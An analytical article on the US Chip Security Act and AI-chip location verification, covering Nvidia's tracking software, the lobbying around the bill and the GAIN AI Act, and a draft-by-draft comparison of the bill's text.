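Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose more about the companies that buy its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

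### Buyers outside the scheme

Nvidia's requirement does not apply to AMD's customers. A smuggler could switch to AMD's chips, and so could an honest neocloud that disliked the software, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its checks light. A mandate would put both companies under the same rules, which might make strict checks easier for Nvidia to maintain.

Resellers are probably a bigger gap. The article on Nvidia's new measures reports that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the server builder, confirmed that it had shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. If that customer was a trading company and not a neocloud, Nvidia's requirement would not have covered it. Even a compulsory tool lists only the machines that somebody has enrolled. To find the others, an auditor would have to compare the tool's list with sales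 records from Nvidia, Gigabyte and any reseller in between.

Nvidia could close part of this gap itself. It has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so it clearly has influence over them. It could also make them enrol each server at its first installation and pass the serial numbers to Nvidia. It hasn't announced such a rule, and a shell company that planned to disappear would ignore it. But Nvidia would learn sooner that the servers had never been switched on where they were supposed to be.

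If Nvidia finds a suspicious gap, it has no general legal duty to tell BIS. It cannot legally keep supplying a customer it knows is smuggling, but it could quietly stop selling and leave the customer to buy from someone else. The chips already delivered might then be in China for months before investigators heard about them.

### What the announcement changes

The November requirement further weakens the claim that location checks may be infeasible on recent Nvidia chips, and it fits Representative Bill Foster's account of what the company had told him privately. Nvidia says customers can customise the data they send, but requiring foreign neoclouds to run monitoring software makes it harder for the company to object to a simple ping on privacy grounds.

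Nvidia hasn't shown that the tool works against customers who want to cheat. It could provide better evidence by publishing how many location checks fail, how many of those failures have innocent explanations, and how often inspectors find the chips at the locations the software reports. It could also hire a team to try the Singapore relay on Nvidia's own equipment.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that exporters can verify locations voluntarily or because BIS makes it a condition of export. BIS could take the second route without a new law by making the use of Fleet Intelligence, or an equivalent from AMD, a condition of the licences it began requiring in November. It could also require exporters to report failed checks. This would be quicker than waiting for rules under the Chip Security Act, but a later administration could drop the condition without asking Congress.

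## Who lobbied on the mandate, and by what means?

Since 2025, chip makers, trade associations, advocacy groups and companies that sell tracking technology have tried to influence whether Congress requires location checks on AI chips.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want, an idea now known as regulatory capture. A rule worth billions to a few companies gives each a strong reason to fight over it, while most voters have too little at stake to pay attention. The theory predicts that Nvidia and AMD would defeat or weaken the Chip Security Act, and that companies with tracking services to sell would lobby for it.

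*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists give research, drafting help and political advice mainly to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators have too little time, staff and expertise to pursue everything they care about, so this help works like a subsidy that lets them do more of what they already wanted to do. On this account, lobbying affects how hard members of Congress work on a bill more than how they vote. Nvidia would therefore concentrate on officials who already wanted to sell more chips abroad, and the bill's supporters on its sponsors.

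Both accounts can be true of the same meeting, because Nvidia knows more than any congressional office about what its firmware can do and has a reason to describe it selectively.

### The trade associations

The industry's first big move was a letter on 21 July 2025 from SIA, TechNet and five other associations to Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The associations asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" (quoted in Transformer) and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead it. They also wanted Congress to increase the enforcement agencies' funding before imposing any technology on companies.

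The letter contained useful information, for example about air-gapped data centres. But the review its signatories proposed had no deadline, so it could also have postponed a mandate for years. The committee did not approve the bill until March 2026, eight months after the letter, though there is no direct evidence that the letter caused the delay.

Other associations made similar arguments. ITI warned in a September 2025 letter that burdensome export restrictions could hold back the adoption of American AI technology worldwide. ITI said the letter gave its members' collective opinion. Companies can use such letters to oppose a bill without doing so under their own names. TechNet later argued that the bill could also have unintended consequences for data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data within its borders.

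It is unclear how independent SIA's position was of Nvidia's. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has sat on SIA's board since 2018 and helped direct its lobbying. A former SIA official told CBS Teter came to dominate the association, and that people grew frustrated because SIA "would just be echoing what Nvidia was saying". The official also said Nvidia vetoed conciliatory phrases such as "we recognize your national security concerns".

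The account comes from one unnamed person. SIA did not respond to CBS, and an Nvidia spokesperson described Teter as forthright and respectful. If the account is right, SIA's March 2026 statement that on-chip checks might be infeasible was not independent support for Nvidia's view, and legislators who heard the same objection from both may have been hearing only Nvidia's position.

### Nvidia's access to the administration

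Nvidia also had unusually direct access to the officials who write and enforce export controls. Three people told CBS News that Teter was in regular contact with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and with Jeff Kessler, who runs BIS. Two of them said Teter sometimes called several times a day. A former Commerce official said people inside the department believed these efforts had shifted its priority from national security to Nvidia's success.

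That is close to what Stigler's theory would predict. But the sources are anonymous, and a former official who disliked the policy might blame Nvidia for a change the president wanted anyway.

In 2025 President Trump planned to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but allowed them after Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, lobbied him at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Huang met Trump again on 3 December 2025, then held a closed-door meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that Huang told journalists Nvidia supported export controls, but that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI. Some of the senators called the discussion productive, but John Kennedy,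 a Louisiana Republican, remained sceptical. Democrats, who were not at the meeting, asked for public testimony instead.

Nvidia also pledged $25 million for Trump's new White House ballroom and gave $1 million to his inaugural fund, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced Approval*. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, are investigating whether these contributions influenced the December 2025 approval of H200 sales to China. Nvidia says its support for the country is independent of any business interests. The pledge came about two months before the approval, but the timing alone does not show that the pledge led to the approval.

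By September 2026 Nvidia and AMD had asked the administration to press Congress to drop restrictions on chip sales to China from the new defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Their main target was the AI Overwatch Act, but they reportedly also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. This suggests that location checks worried them less than an outright ban on selling their best chips to China.

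### What the spending disclosures show

American law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. Companies report a total and list the issues they lobbied on, but they do not break down the spending by bill or state which side they took. The reports therefore do not show how much anyone spent on the Chip Security Act.

In its official disclosure for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million in lobbying expenses across five subject areas, including trade, energy, labour and defence. The Chip Security Act appears only in the trade entry, alongside the AI Overwatch Act, the defence bill and a bill on remote access to chips. Nvidia's lobbyists on trade contacted both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three White House offices. Four of these five lobbyists had worked in government, including one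 as legislative director for Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

The following table shows Nvidia's spending in some other quarters. The figures come from Quiver Quantitative's summaries of the filings, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The issues in the last row come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

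| Quarter | Nvidia's total, all issues | Chip policy issues in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $940,000 | Export controls, including a new BIS rule |
| July to September 2025 | $1.9 million | Trade policy and export control reform |
| October to December 2025 | $1.46 million | Chip Security Act, defence bill |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million | Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act, remote access, defence bill |
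| July to September 2026 | $2.15 million | Export controls |

Nvidia spent $4.95 million on lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. That was less than a fifth of what Meta spent. CBS reports that the number of lobbyists on Nvidia's payroll rose from four in 2022 to 34 in 2025. Some of this growth would probably have happened without a fight over exports, because Nvidia became the world's most valuable company in those years and had more business before the government.

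The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight puts Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at $6 million, about $1 million more than Issue One does. Infobae notes that Nvidia counts its lobbying under the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law, so comparisons are approximate. CBS describes a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million but does not break this figure down. Using Issue One's figure, Nvidia's 2025 spending and SIA's $1.8 million add up to less than $7 million across all the issues they worked on.

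Campaign donations seem to have mattered little. SIA's political action committee (PAC), which collects money for candidates, gave McCaul $11,000 over ten years, more than it gave any other legislator, and it gave Meeks $2,500. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0. Nvidia set up its own PAC only in August 2026, around the time it hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official, to run its external affairs (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*).

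### The campaign for the bill

Supporters began pressing for the bill soon after its introduction. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that existing export controls had "a number of very glaring gaps", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress urged to pass two bills to tighten chip export controls* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told the same hearing that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design and monitor the controls.

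The campaign intensified in March 2026, when prosecutors brought charges that supporters could cite. FDD Action published its endorsement on 25 March, shortly before the House committee voted. The same day, the Justice Department announced charges against two Americans and a Chinese national over an alleged plot to send 600 Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. The conservative magazine Washington Examiner cited that case and the Super Micro case in an editorial supporting the bill, *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

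Think tanks provided much of the technical argument. The low estimates of what firmware and landmark servers would cost come from IAPS, whose researchers favour location verification. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill outright. Their work fits Hall and Deardorff's account well, because most congressional offices could not have designed a ping system or estimated its cost, and the sponsors could use existing research. The research may be sound, but legislators had few detailed cost estimates from anyone without a position on the bill. Nvidia could have provided its own figures but apparently chose not to publish any.

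It is often hard to find out who funds this work, because American non-profits generally do not have to name their donors publicly. One link is known because Transformer, which covered the bill in 2025 and quoted James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute on its feasibility, disclosed that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Without the disclosure, a reader could have taken the article and Petrie for unconnected sources, though the donation does not make him wrong about where Nvidia stores its keys.

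Some supporters have a plain commercial interest. In June 2026, six companies that track sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They included Multibeam, Fortaegis and GeoComply, which checks that customers of companies such as FanDuel and the BBC are in an approved area. The signatories called location verification technically feasible and predicted that it would bring chip makers "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions".

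NBC points out that these companies would probably benefit from the requirements. Stigler's theory applies to them as well as to Nvidia, since a company can profit from a rule that forces others to buy its product. Without figures, their prediction about sales deserves no more trust than the chip makers' prediction of lost sales, and neither deserves much. But they have relevant experience, and they would look foolish if Commerce relied on their claims and their products failed.

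Anthropic's interests are less direct. It competes with Chinese AI developers, so it benefits if they have fewer chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls. Transformer reports a suspicion that Anthropic can risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls among its main issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter it spent $2.11 million, almost the same amount as Nvidia.

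Supporters of export controls had some money behind them, but not the whole AI industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was exaggerating, at least about export controls, when he told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relays reports from congressional aides and lobbyists that OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls on chip sales to China.

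### The GAIN AI Act

A year before the Chip Security Act reached the final defence bill, Nvidia defeated a different chip measure at the same stage. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, came from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren. It did not concern the location of chips. It would have made chip makers serve American customers before they sold advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. According to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*, a company that wanted an export licence would have had to certify that:

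- it had offered the chips to American buyers first;
- it had no backlog of American orders, and the export would not create one;
- foreign customers were not getting better prices or terms;
- foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their own home market.

The dispute was mainly about whether there was a shortage. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the conservative think tank American Compass argued that there was. In a letter to senators, ARI (2025) quoted Huang telling investors that August, "Everything's sold out." Nvidia later said that he was talking about renting chips in the cloud, not buying them, and that H20 sales did not reduce its supply of other products. Gregory Allen of CSIS disagreed and told Transformer that every chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere. The H20 and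 the better chips also needed some of the same scarce inputs, such as high-bandwidth memory.

ARI also argued that if chips were as plentiful as Nvidia said, the company could meet American demand, sign the certification and export the rest, so the bill would cost it nothing.

Responding for SIA in a letter to congressional leaders on 5 September, Neuffer (2025) pointed out that many chips are made to order and take a long time to produce. The bill might treat this normal wait as a backlog, in which case no company could honestly sign. Neuffer also argued that any American could hold up an export indefinitely just by expressing interest in the chips. If this reading was correct, the bill would have stopped many sales even without a shortage. Congress could have addressed the problem by defining a backlog more narrowly and giving American buyers a deadline, but SIA asked Congress to remove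 the whole provision.

The two sides disagreed about which countries the bill covered. Neuffer wrote that it would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and to chips for games consoles. Four days later, ARI wrote that the bill placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. Both may have been accurate about the provisions they described, because ARI was describing only the duty to serve Americans first, while Neuffer was also describing the licensing rules.

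On 9 October 2025, the Senate passed its defence bill with the GAIN AI Act included. In the House, a similar proposal from John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi never got a floor vote, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep the Senate's language. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, pressed them to drop it, arguing that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips was more important than limiting sales.

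Nvidia's customers were divided or quiet. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, which would have protected their access to chips. None of the leading AI developers published a formal statement on it. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that the developers were afraid of Nvidia: "They can move you to the back of the line." MacKenzie was campaigning for the bill and gave no example, but the fear is plausible when one supplier decides who gets scarce chips.

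In early December 2025 the negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Huang was in Washington that week and called the decision "wise". The negotiators seem to have made up their minds by the time of his meetings on 3 December, so those meetings probably came at the end of the campaign and did not decide its outcome.

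Lobbying spending does not explain the result well. From July to September 2025, Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying and Microsoft $2 million, compared with Nvidia's $1.9 million. Both companies lobby on far more issues than Nvidia, but they could have afforded to match its effort. Nvidia had the White House on its side, and the House had never adopted the provision, so opponents of the GAIN AI Act needed to win only one negotiation to block it.

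### Did Nvidia spend $5 million against it?

At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the bill, The Business Times reports. That is almost exactly what Nvidia spent on all its lobbying in 2025, $4.95 million, which covered issues from energy to workforce development.

Nvidia's two lobbying reports for the second half of 2025, when Congress was fighting over the GAIN AI Act, total about $3.4 million. Only part of that can have gone toward one bill, so Banks's figure is too high according to the official numbers. Nvidia could have spent anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to most of the $3.4 million on the bill. These reports also exclude what SIA spent on its own campaign. Nvidia had 34 lobbyists that year, so "dozens of lobbyists" is fair, although they also worked on other matters.

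Banks also reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he did not recall this and claimed not to know the bill's details. But reporters had heard him say in December 2025 that it was "even more detrimental" than an earlier export rule. Huang may have forgotten the remark, but it is harder to believe that Nvidia's chief executive knew little about a bill the company had fought for months.

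### The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy. Nvidia dismissed the rule as based on "doomer science fiction" and listed it among its lobbying issues in its filing for the first quarter of 2025. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

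Nvidia got what it wanted, but the new administration had its own reasons to drop its predecessor's policy. The case fits Hall and Deardorff's theory at least as well as Stigler's, because Nvidia gave arguments to officials who were already inclined to agree.

Something similar may have happened in March 2026, when Commerce withdrew a draft replacement that would have required buyers of medium-sized clusters to accept on-site inspections by American officials, and the largest buyers to invest in the United States (Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation, and an official said it had never got beyond an early stage. Chip makers had reason to be pleased, but there is no evidence that they caused the withdrawal.

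### Why the balance shifted in 2026

Support in Congress for tighter controls was already growing while Nvidia still had influence in the White House. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2, although Sacks had publicly opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Mast, the bill's sponsor, replied that Sacks could recommend H200 sales to Trump, but that he himself would advise against them.

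The March prosecutions then made it harder to deny that smuggling was a problem. Nvidia's lobbying reached a record level that summer, but by November the Senate's defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which aims to stop American allies from selling chipmaking equipment to China.

They could still have been removed in the final negotiations, as the GAIN AI Act was. The House had again passed a defence bill without comparable limits on exports (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Two events in November made their removal much less likely.

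Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, in part by opposing the AI industry and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker of the House in January, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the bill. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that Republican leaders now had a reason to settle the terms themselves before they lost their majorities, and notes how quickly they changed their tone. Mike Johnson, the current Speaker, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits highly probable.

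Megaspeed, a Singapore company, came under investigation over whether it had helped divert Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia had played down the problem of chip smuggling.

Stigler's theory helps explain why this mattered so much. Concentrated interests do best when few voters are paying attention, and few had followed the GAIN AI Act. After November, a legislator who quietly helped Nvidia remove a provision from the defence bill would have had to defend that decision on television. Nvidia had the same lawyers and lobbyists as before, but its allies in Congress now risked much more by helping it.

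The White House also changed its approach after lobbying against the GAIN AI Act in 2025. A year later it had not endorsed the three bills, but it had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and its officials had given technical feedback on the Match Act (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). This involvement suggests that the White House had accepted that some version of both bills might pass.

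Trump could still veto the package, but only by rejecting the whole defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the bill's increase in military spending and money for the Iran war. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, would have preferred Congress to vote on the three measures separately, so that each member had to take a public position. Because the measures are in the defence bill, a member can vote for the Chip Security Act without saying whether location checks are a good idea.

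## How did the Chip Security Act change, and how much of that was lobbying?

Between May 2025 and June 2026, the sponsors of the Chip Security Act gave companies more ways to comply and the Commerce Department more discretion. The House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, said in March 2026 that the bill had benefited from "the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but he did not say which edits came from whom. The best evidence of industry influence concerns a study of feasibility and cost, which trade associations had publicly requested. Some other edits fix drafting problems, and a few make the bill harder on companies.

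### The versions compared

Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill on 8 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress, a week before Huizenga introduced the House version. A marked-up rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), is dated 15 July. An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill. Huizenga then adapted the rewrite for that year's defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), printed on 29 August.

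The table compares these drafts with the original House text and the amendment of 28 June 2026, which Huizenga offered to the next defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version between those two, in March 2026.

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a check must do | "Implement" location verification | "Implement" (July) or "permit" (August) location verification | Verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
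| Checks named in the text | None | Audits, certifications by US-based companies, pings | The same, plus attestations by other operators that Commerce trusts |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | The rule "may" require reports of failed checks |
| Later improvements | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them |
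| Who must supply data for Commerce's record | Licence holders | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips |
| Kill switches, geofencing and new hardware | No limits | Nothing directs Commerce to require them | The same, with some different wording |
| Exemptions | None | Contract manufacturers, and products not marketed for AI data centres | These, plus ordinary central processors and network switch chips |
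| Competitiveness waiver | None | Possible if another trade rule fails, with 7 days' notice | Possible after three findings, with 30 days' notice |
| Study before the first rule | None | None | Feasibility and cost, within 210 days |

### From location to diversion

The original bill required chips to be "outfitted with" a mechanism before export. Its definition of a mechanism included physical security, so an audit might have qualified, but the wording suggested something on the chip. The July draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and named audits and certifications as options. The committee version of March 2026, as Rehman quotes it, dropped the general duty to verify location and covered only whether a chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern.

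It also dropped the words "before it is exported". They had made little sense since July, because an auditor can inspect a chip at the buyer's site only after export.

These changes help exporters most, particularly American cloud companies that can attest to chips they already control. BIS would have fewer harmless moves to investigate, but it would also lose some early warnings. Under the original reporting duty, a licence holder that learned of an unauthorised move from Malaysia to Thailand had to tell BIS, whether or not the chips later went to China.

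The March version was also stricter about when companies had to report. The original version required a report only if a company obtained "credible information" that something was wrong, which might not have covered a chip that had merely stopped responding. The March version required a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs.

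### Longer deadlines and optional improvements

The extra six months give exporters time to test their systems and BIS time to write a workable rule. But at the rate implied by Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, smugglers would move about 140,000 chips to China in that time. Even without the delay, the first checks would have caught only some of them.

The delay for later improvements also grew, from three years to four. The original bill gave Commerce one year to assess them and two more to require them, while the June text allows two years for each step. If President Trump signed the defence package on 31 December 2026, chip makers might not have to add a better check until the end of 2030.

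Commerce might also never require a further mechanism, because "shall" had become "may" by March 2026. If smugglers found a cheap way to fool the first pings, BIS could leave the old check in place, and chip makers could try to persuade it to do so. The change is smaller than it looks because the original "shall" applied only to mechanisms that Commerce found appropriate, and an unwilling department could have found that none were. The August 2025 amendment was the strictest version on this point, since it required Commerce to mandate any enhancement the department identified.

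The later versions also narrowed what Commerce had to study. The original bill listed "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, but neither is in the August 2025 amendment or the June 2026 text. Their removal benefits honest customers as well as exporters, although the general clause on unauthorised use remains.

Some edits just fixed drafting mistakes. The July and August drafts gave Commerce two years to assess improvements but required it to report the results after one year. The June text allows two years for both. The August amendment also contains a drafter's bracketed question about which record Commerce should keep.

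### Exclusions, exemptions and the waiver

The July 2025 draft already said that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or a "hardware-based" location mechanism. The June text changed the last item to a mechanism "that requires physical changes to hardware". This helps supporters of pings, because a ping relies on a key stored in the chip's hardware, and opponents could have called the ping hardware-based under the old wording. A firmware update to an existing Nvidia chip now fits more clearly within the bill.

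Another edit also favours enforcement. The 2025 drafts said that nothing in the bill directed Commerce to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but the June text says "meaningfully undermine". Almost any new function adds some risk, so exporters could have used the older wording to argue against nearly every technical check.

A smuggler gains little from the exemption for contract manufacturers such as TSMC when an American designer is still responsible for the chip. The exemption matters more when the designer is a front for a Chinese company, as in the allegation about Huawei and TSMC. BIS would have to rely on its other rules to stop such a front.

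Exempting products not for data centres reduces the burden on makers of gaming cards and gives BIS fewer devices to supervise. It also leaves smugglers an alternative, since powerful gaming cards can run AI models, though thousands of them are harder to combine into one system. Commerce must routinely update its list of covered products, so it could respond if a company sold a data-centre chip under another label.

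The waiver would let Commerce suspend the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness, but the June text makes this difficult. Commerce would have to find all of the following:

- The checks place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- The checks are inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Commerce's other export control powers have not adequately dealt with the large supply of foreign chips that are not subject to the checks.

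It would have to consult three other departments and give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. A claim that Nvidia was losing customers to Huawei would not be enough.

The 2025 drafts let Commerce waive the checks with just seven days' notice if it had first applied a foreign direct product rule to competing chips and the rule had failed to solve the problem. Such a rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The newer waiver doesn't require Commerce to issue one first, but it is probably harder to use overall. If Commerce used the newer waiver broadly, smugglers would no longer face the new checks.

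### What changed after the committee vote

The March version required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce sends to Congress within 210 days. This may be the most important edit to the bill, because Commerce would write the recommendations that limit its own duty.

Suppose Commerce recommends attestations for American cloud companies and an annual audit for everyone else. Under the March wording, a member of Congress could object that pings were also practicable for new Blackwell chips in Malaysia, so Commerce had to require them. Under the June wording, Commerce could reply that it was following its recommendations. Those recommendations must describe mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling", but they must also be technically feasible and cost-effective and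 ensure American technology leadership. Commerce would decide how to balance these aims.

The June wording also creates a problem if the report is late. Commerce must still require checks within a year, but it would not yet have submitted the recommendations that those checks must be consistent with. An exporter might argue that it had no duty yet. Congress could prevent this by applying the March standard until Commerce submits its report.

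Both versions limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Nvidia's November announcement about Fleet Intelligence therefore also matters legally, because Nvidia now requires the software for some foreign customers and would have difficulty arguing that no form of location verification was feasible at the end of 2026. A better method invented in 2027 would probably have to wait for the later improvements.

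The reporting duty also became weaker. The March text required Commerce's final rule to include a requirement to tell BIS about failed checks, but the June text says the rule "may" include one. Without that requirement, an exporter could find that 500 of a customer's 10,000 chips in Johor had stopped responding, get no good explanation from the customer, and spend months investigating privately while a smuggler ordered more chips. BIS might not find out until it asked for the records.

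Making the whole reporting requirement optional goes further than the problem of false alarms justifies. BIS could not usefully read a report on every broken network cable, which is a reasonable argument for some flexibility. But Congress could have kept the requirement and let Commerce set a minimum size, such as 1% of a customer's chips.

### Two failed attempts and a third

With the August 2025 amendment, the sponsors tried to pass the Chip Security Act through that year's defence bill, but the Act did not become law with the bill. *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*, MeriTalk's December summary of the final text, did not mention the Act. Most of the public fight over chips had been about the GAIN AI Act.

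On 3 March, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged members to support the Chip Security Act at the committee's next meeting on legislation. The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote that day, perhaps because members approved the bill by voice before recording their votes.

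The June amendment did not get the bill through the House. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July 2026. That bill did not include comparable limits on chip exports. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the defence bill eight days earlier. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the bill's funding level, so the delay had little to do with chips.

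By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, The Korea Times reported. Bill Foster, the leading Democratic sponsor in the House, wrote on 9 November that it was time to get it "across the finish line". The act remained in the combined text after private talks between House and Senate negotiators. The White House and other parts of the administration usually lobby for their last changes during these talks, according to The Business Times. Opponents had removed the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier.

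After Tim Scott gave the last approval on 3 December, people who described the talks to The Business Times said the three chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". They also said Commerce would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so companies still seem to have a choice of checks. But even replacing "may" with "shall" could turn an option into a requirement, and the Senate's wording may differ from Huizenga's. Until the negotiators publish the text, the June amendment is only a guide to the final law.

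### Matching the edits to requests

An edit to the bill that helps chip makers is weak evidence that they caused it. A stronger case requires that they asked for roughly the same change beforehand. It also matters whether the sponsors would have made the edit anyway.

Let *a* be the chance that the sponsors make an edit if a company asks for it, and *b* the chance that they make it if nobody asks. When a company has asked and the sponsors have made the edit, the probability that the request made the difference is about

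(*a* − *b*) / *a*

This calculation assumes that asking never makes an edit less likely. If the sponsors would fix an unrealistic deadline 60% of the time without a request and 90% of the time with one, the chance that a request caused a fix that followed it is only a third. For an unusual edit that they would make 10% of the time without a request and 60% with one, the chance is 83%. Nobody can measure these probabilities for the Chip Security Act, but the calculation shows why a sensible request may have changed little even if the sponsors granted it.

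The table applies this test to the main edits. The last column is a judgement, and private meetings could change it.

| Edit | Earliest version with it | Closest earlier public request | Other likely causes | Evidence for industry lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year instead of 180 days | July 2025 | None known | BIS needs time to write rules | Weak |
| Audits and attestations | July 2025 | None known | Isolated sites and older chips | Moderate |
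| No kill switch required | July 2025 | None known from Nvidia | Security concerns in Congress | Moderate |
| Diversion instead of location | March 2026 | Trade associations questioned location technology in July 2025 | Audits did not fit the old wording | Moderate |
| Optional improvements | March 2026 | None this specific | Agencies like discretion | Weak |
| Study of feasibility and cost | June 2026 | Trade associations asked for a feasibility review in July 2025 | Caution about a new technology | Fairly strong |
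| Duty limited by Commerce's recommendations | June 2026 | SIA opposed "blanket mandates" in March 2026 | Advice from the administration | Moderate |
| Optional reports of failed checks | June 2026 | None known | BIS's workload | Weak |

Neither Nvidia's statement against backdoors and kill switches nor the seven trade associations' letter to the House committee can have caused the July edits, unless someone changed the draft later without changing its date. The draft, which already excluded kill switches, is dated 15 July 2025. The associations sent their letter on 21 July, and Nvidia published its statement on 5 August.

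Private lobbying could still have caused the changes. Former congressional staffers say Nvidia told them in 2025 that location checks could not work. Foster, an original co-sponsor, had said in May 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so a draft that excluded kill switches looks like a concession on his part. He may have made it to satisfy companies or to keep the support of colleagues who worried about security.

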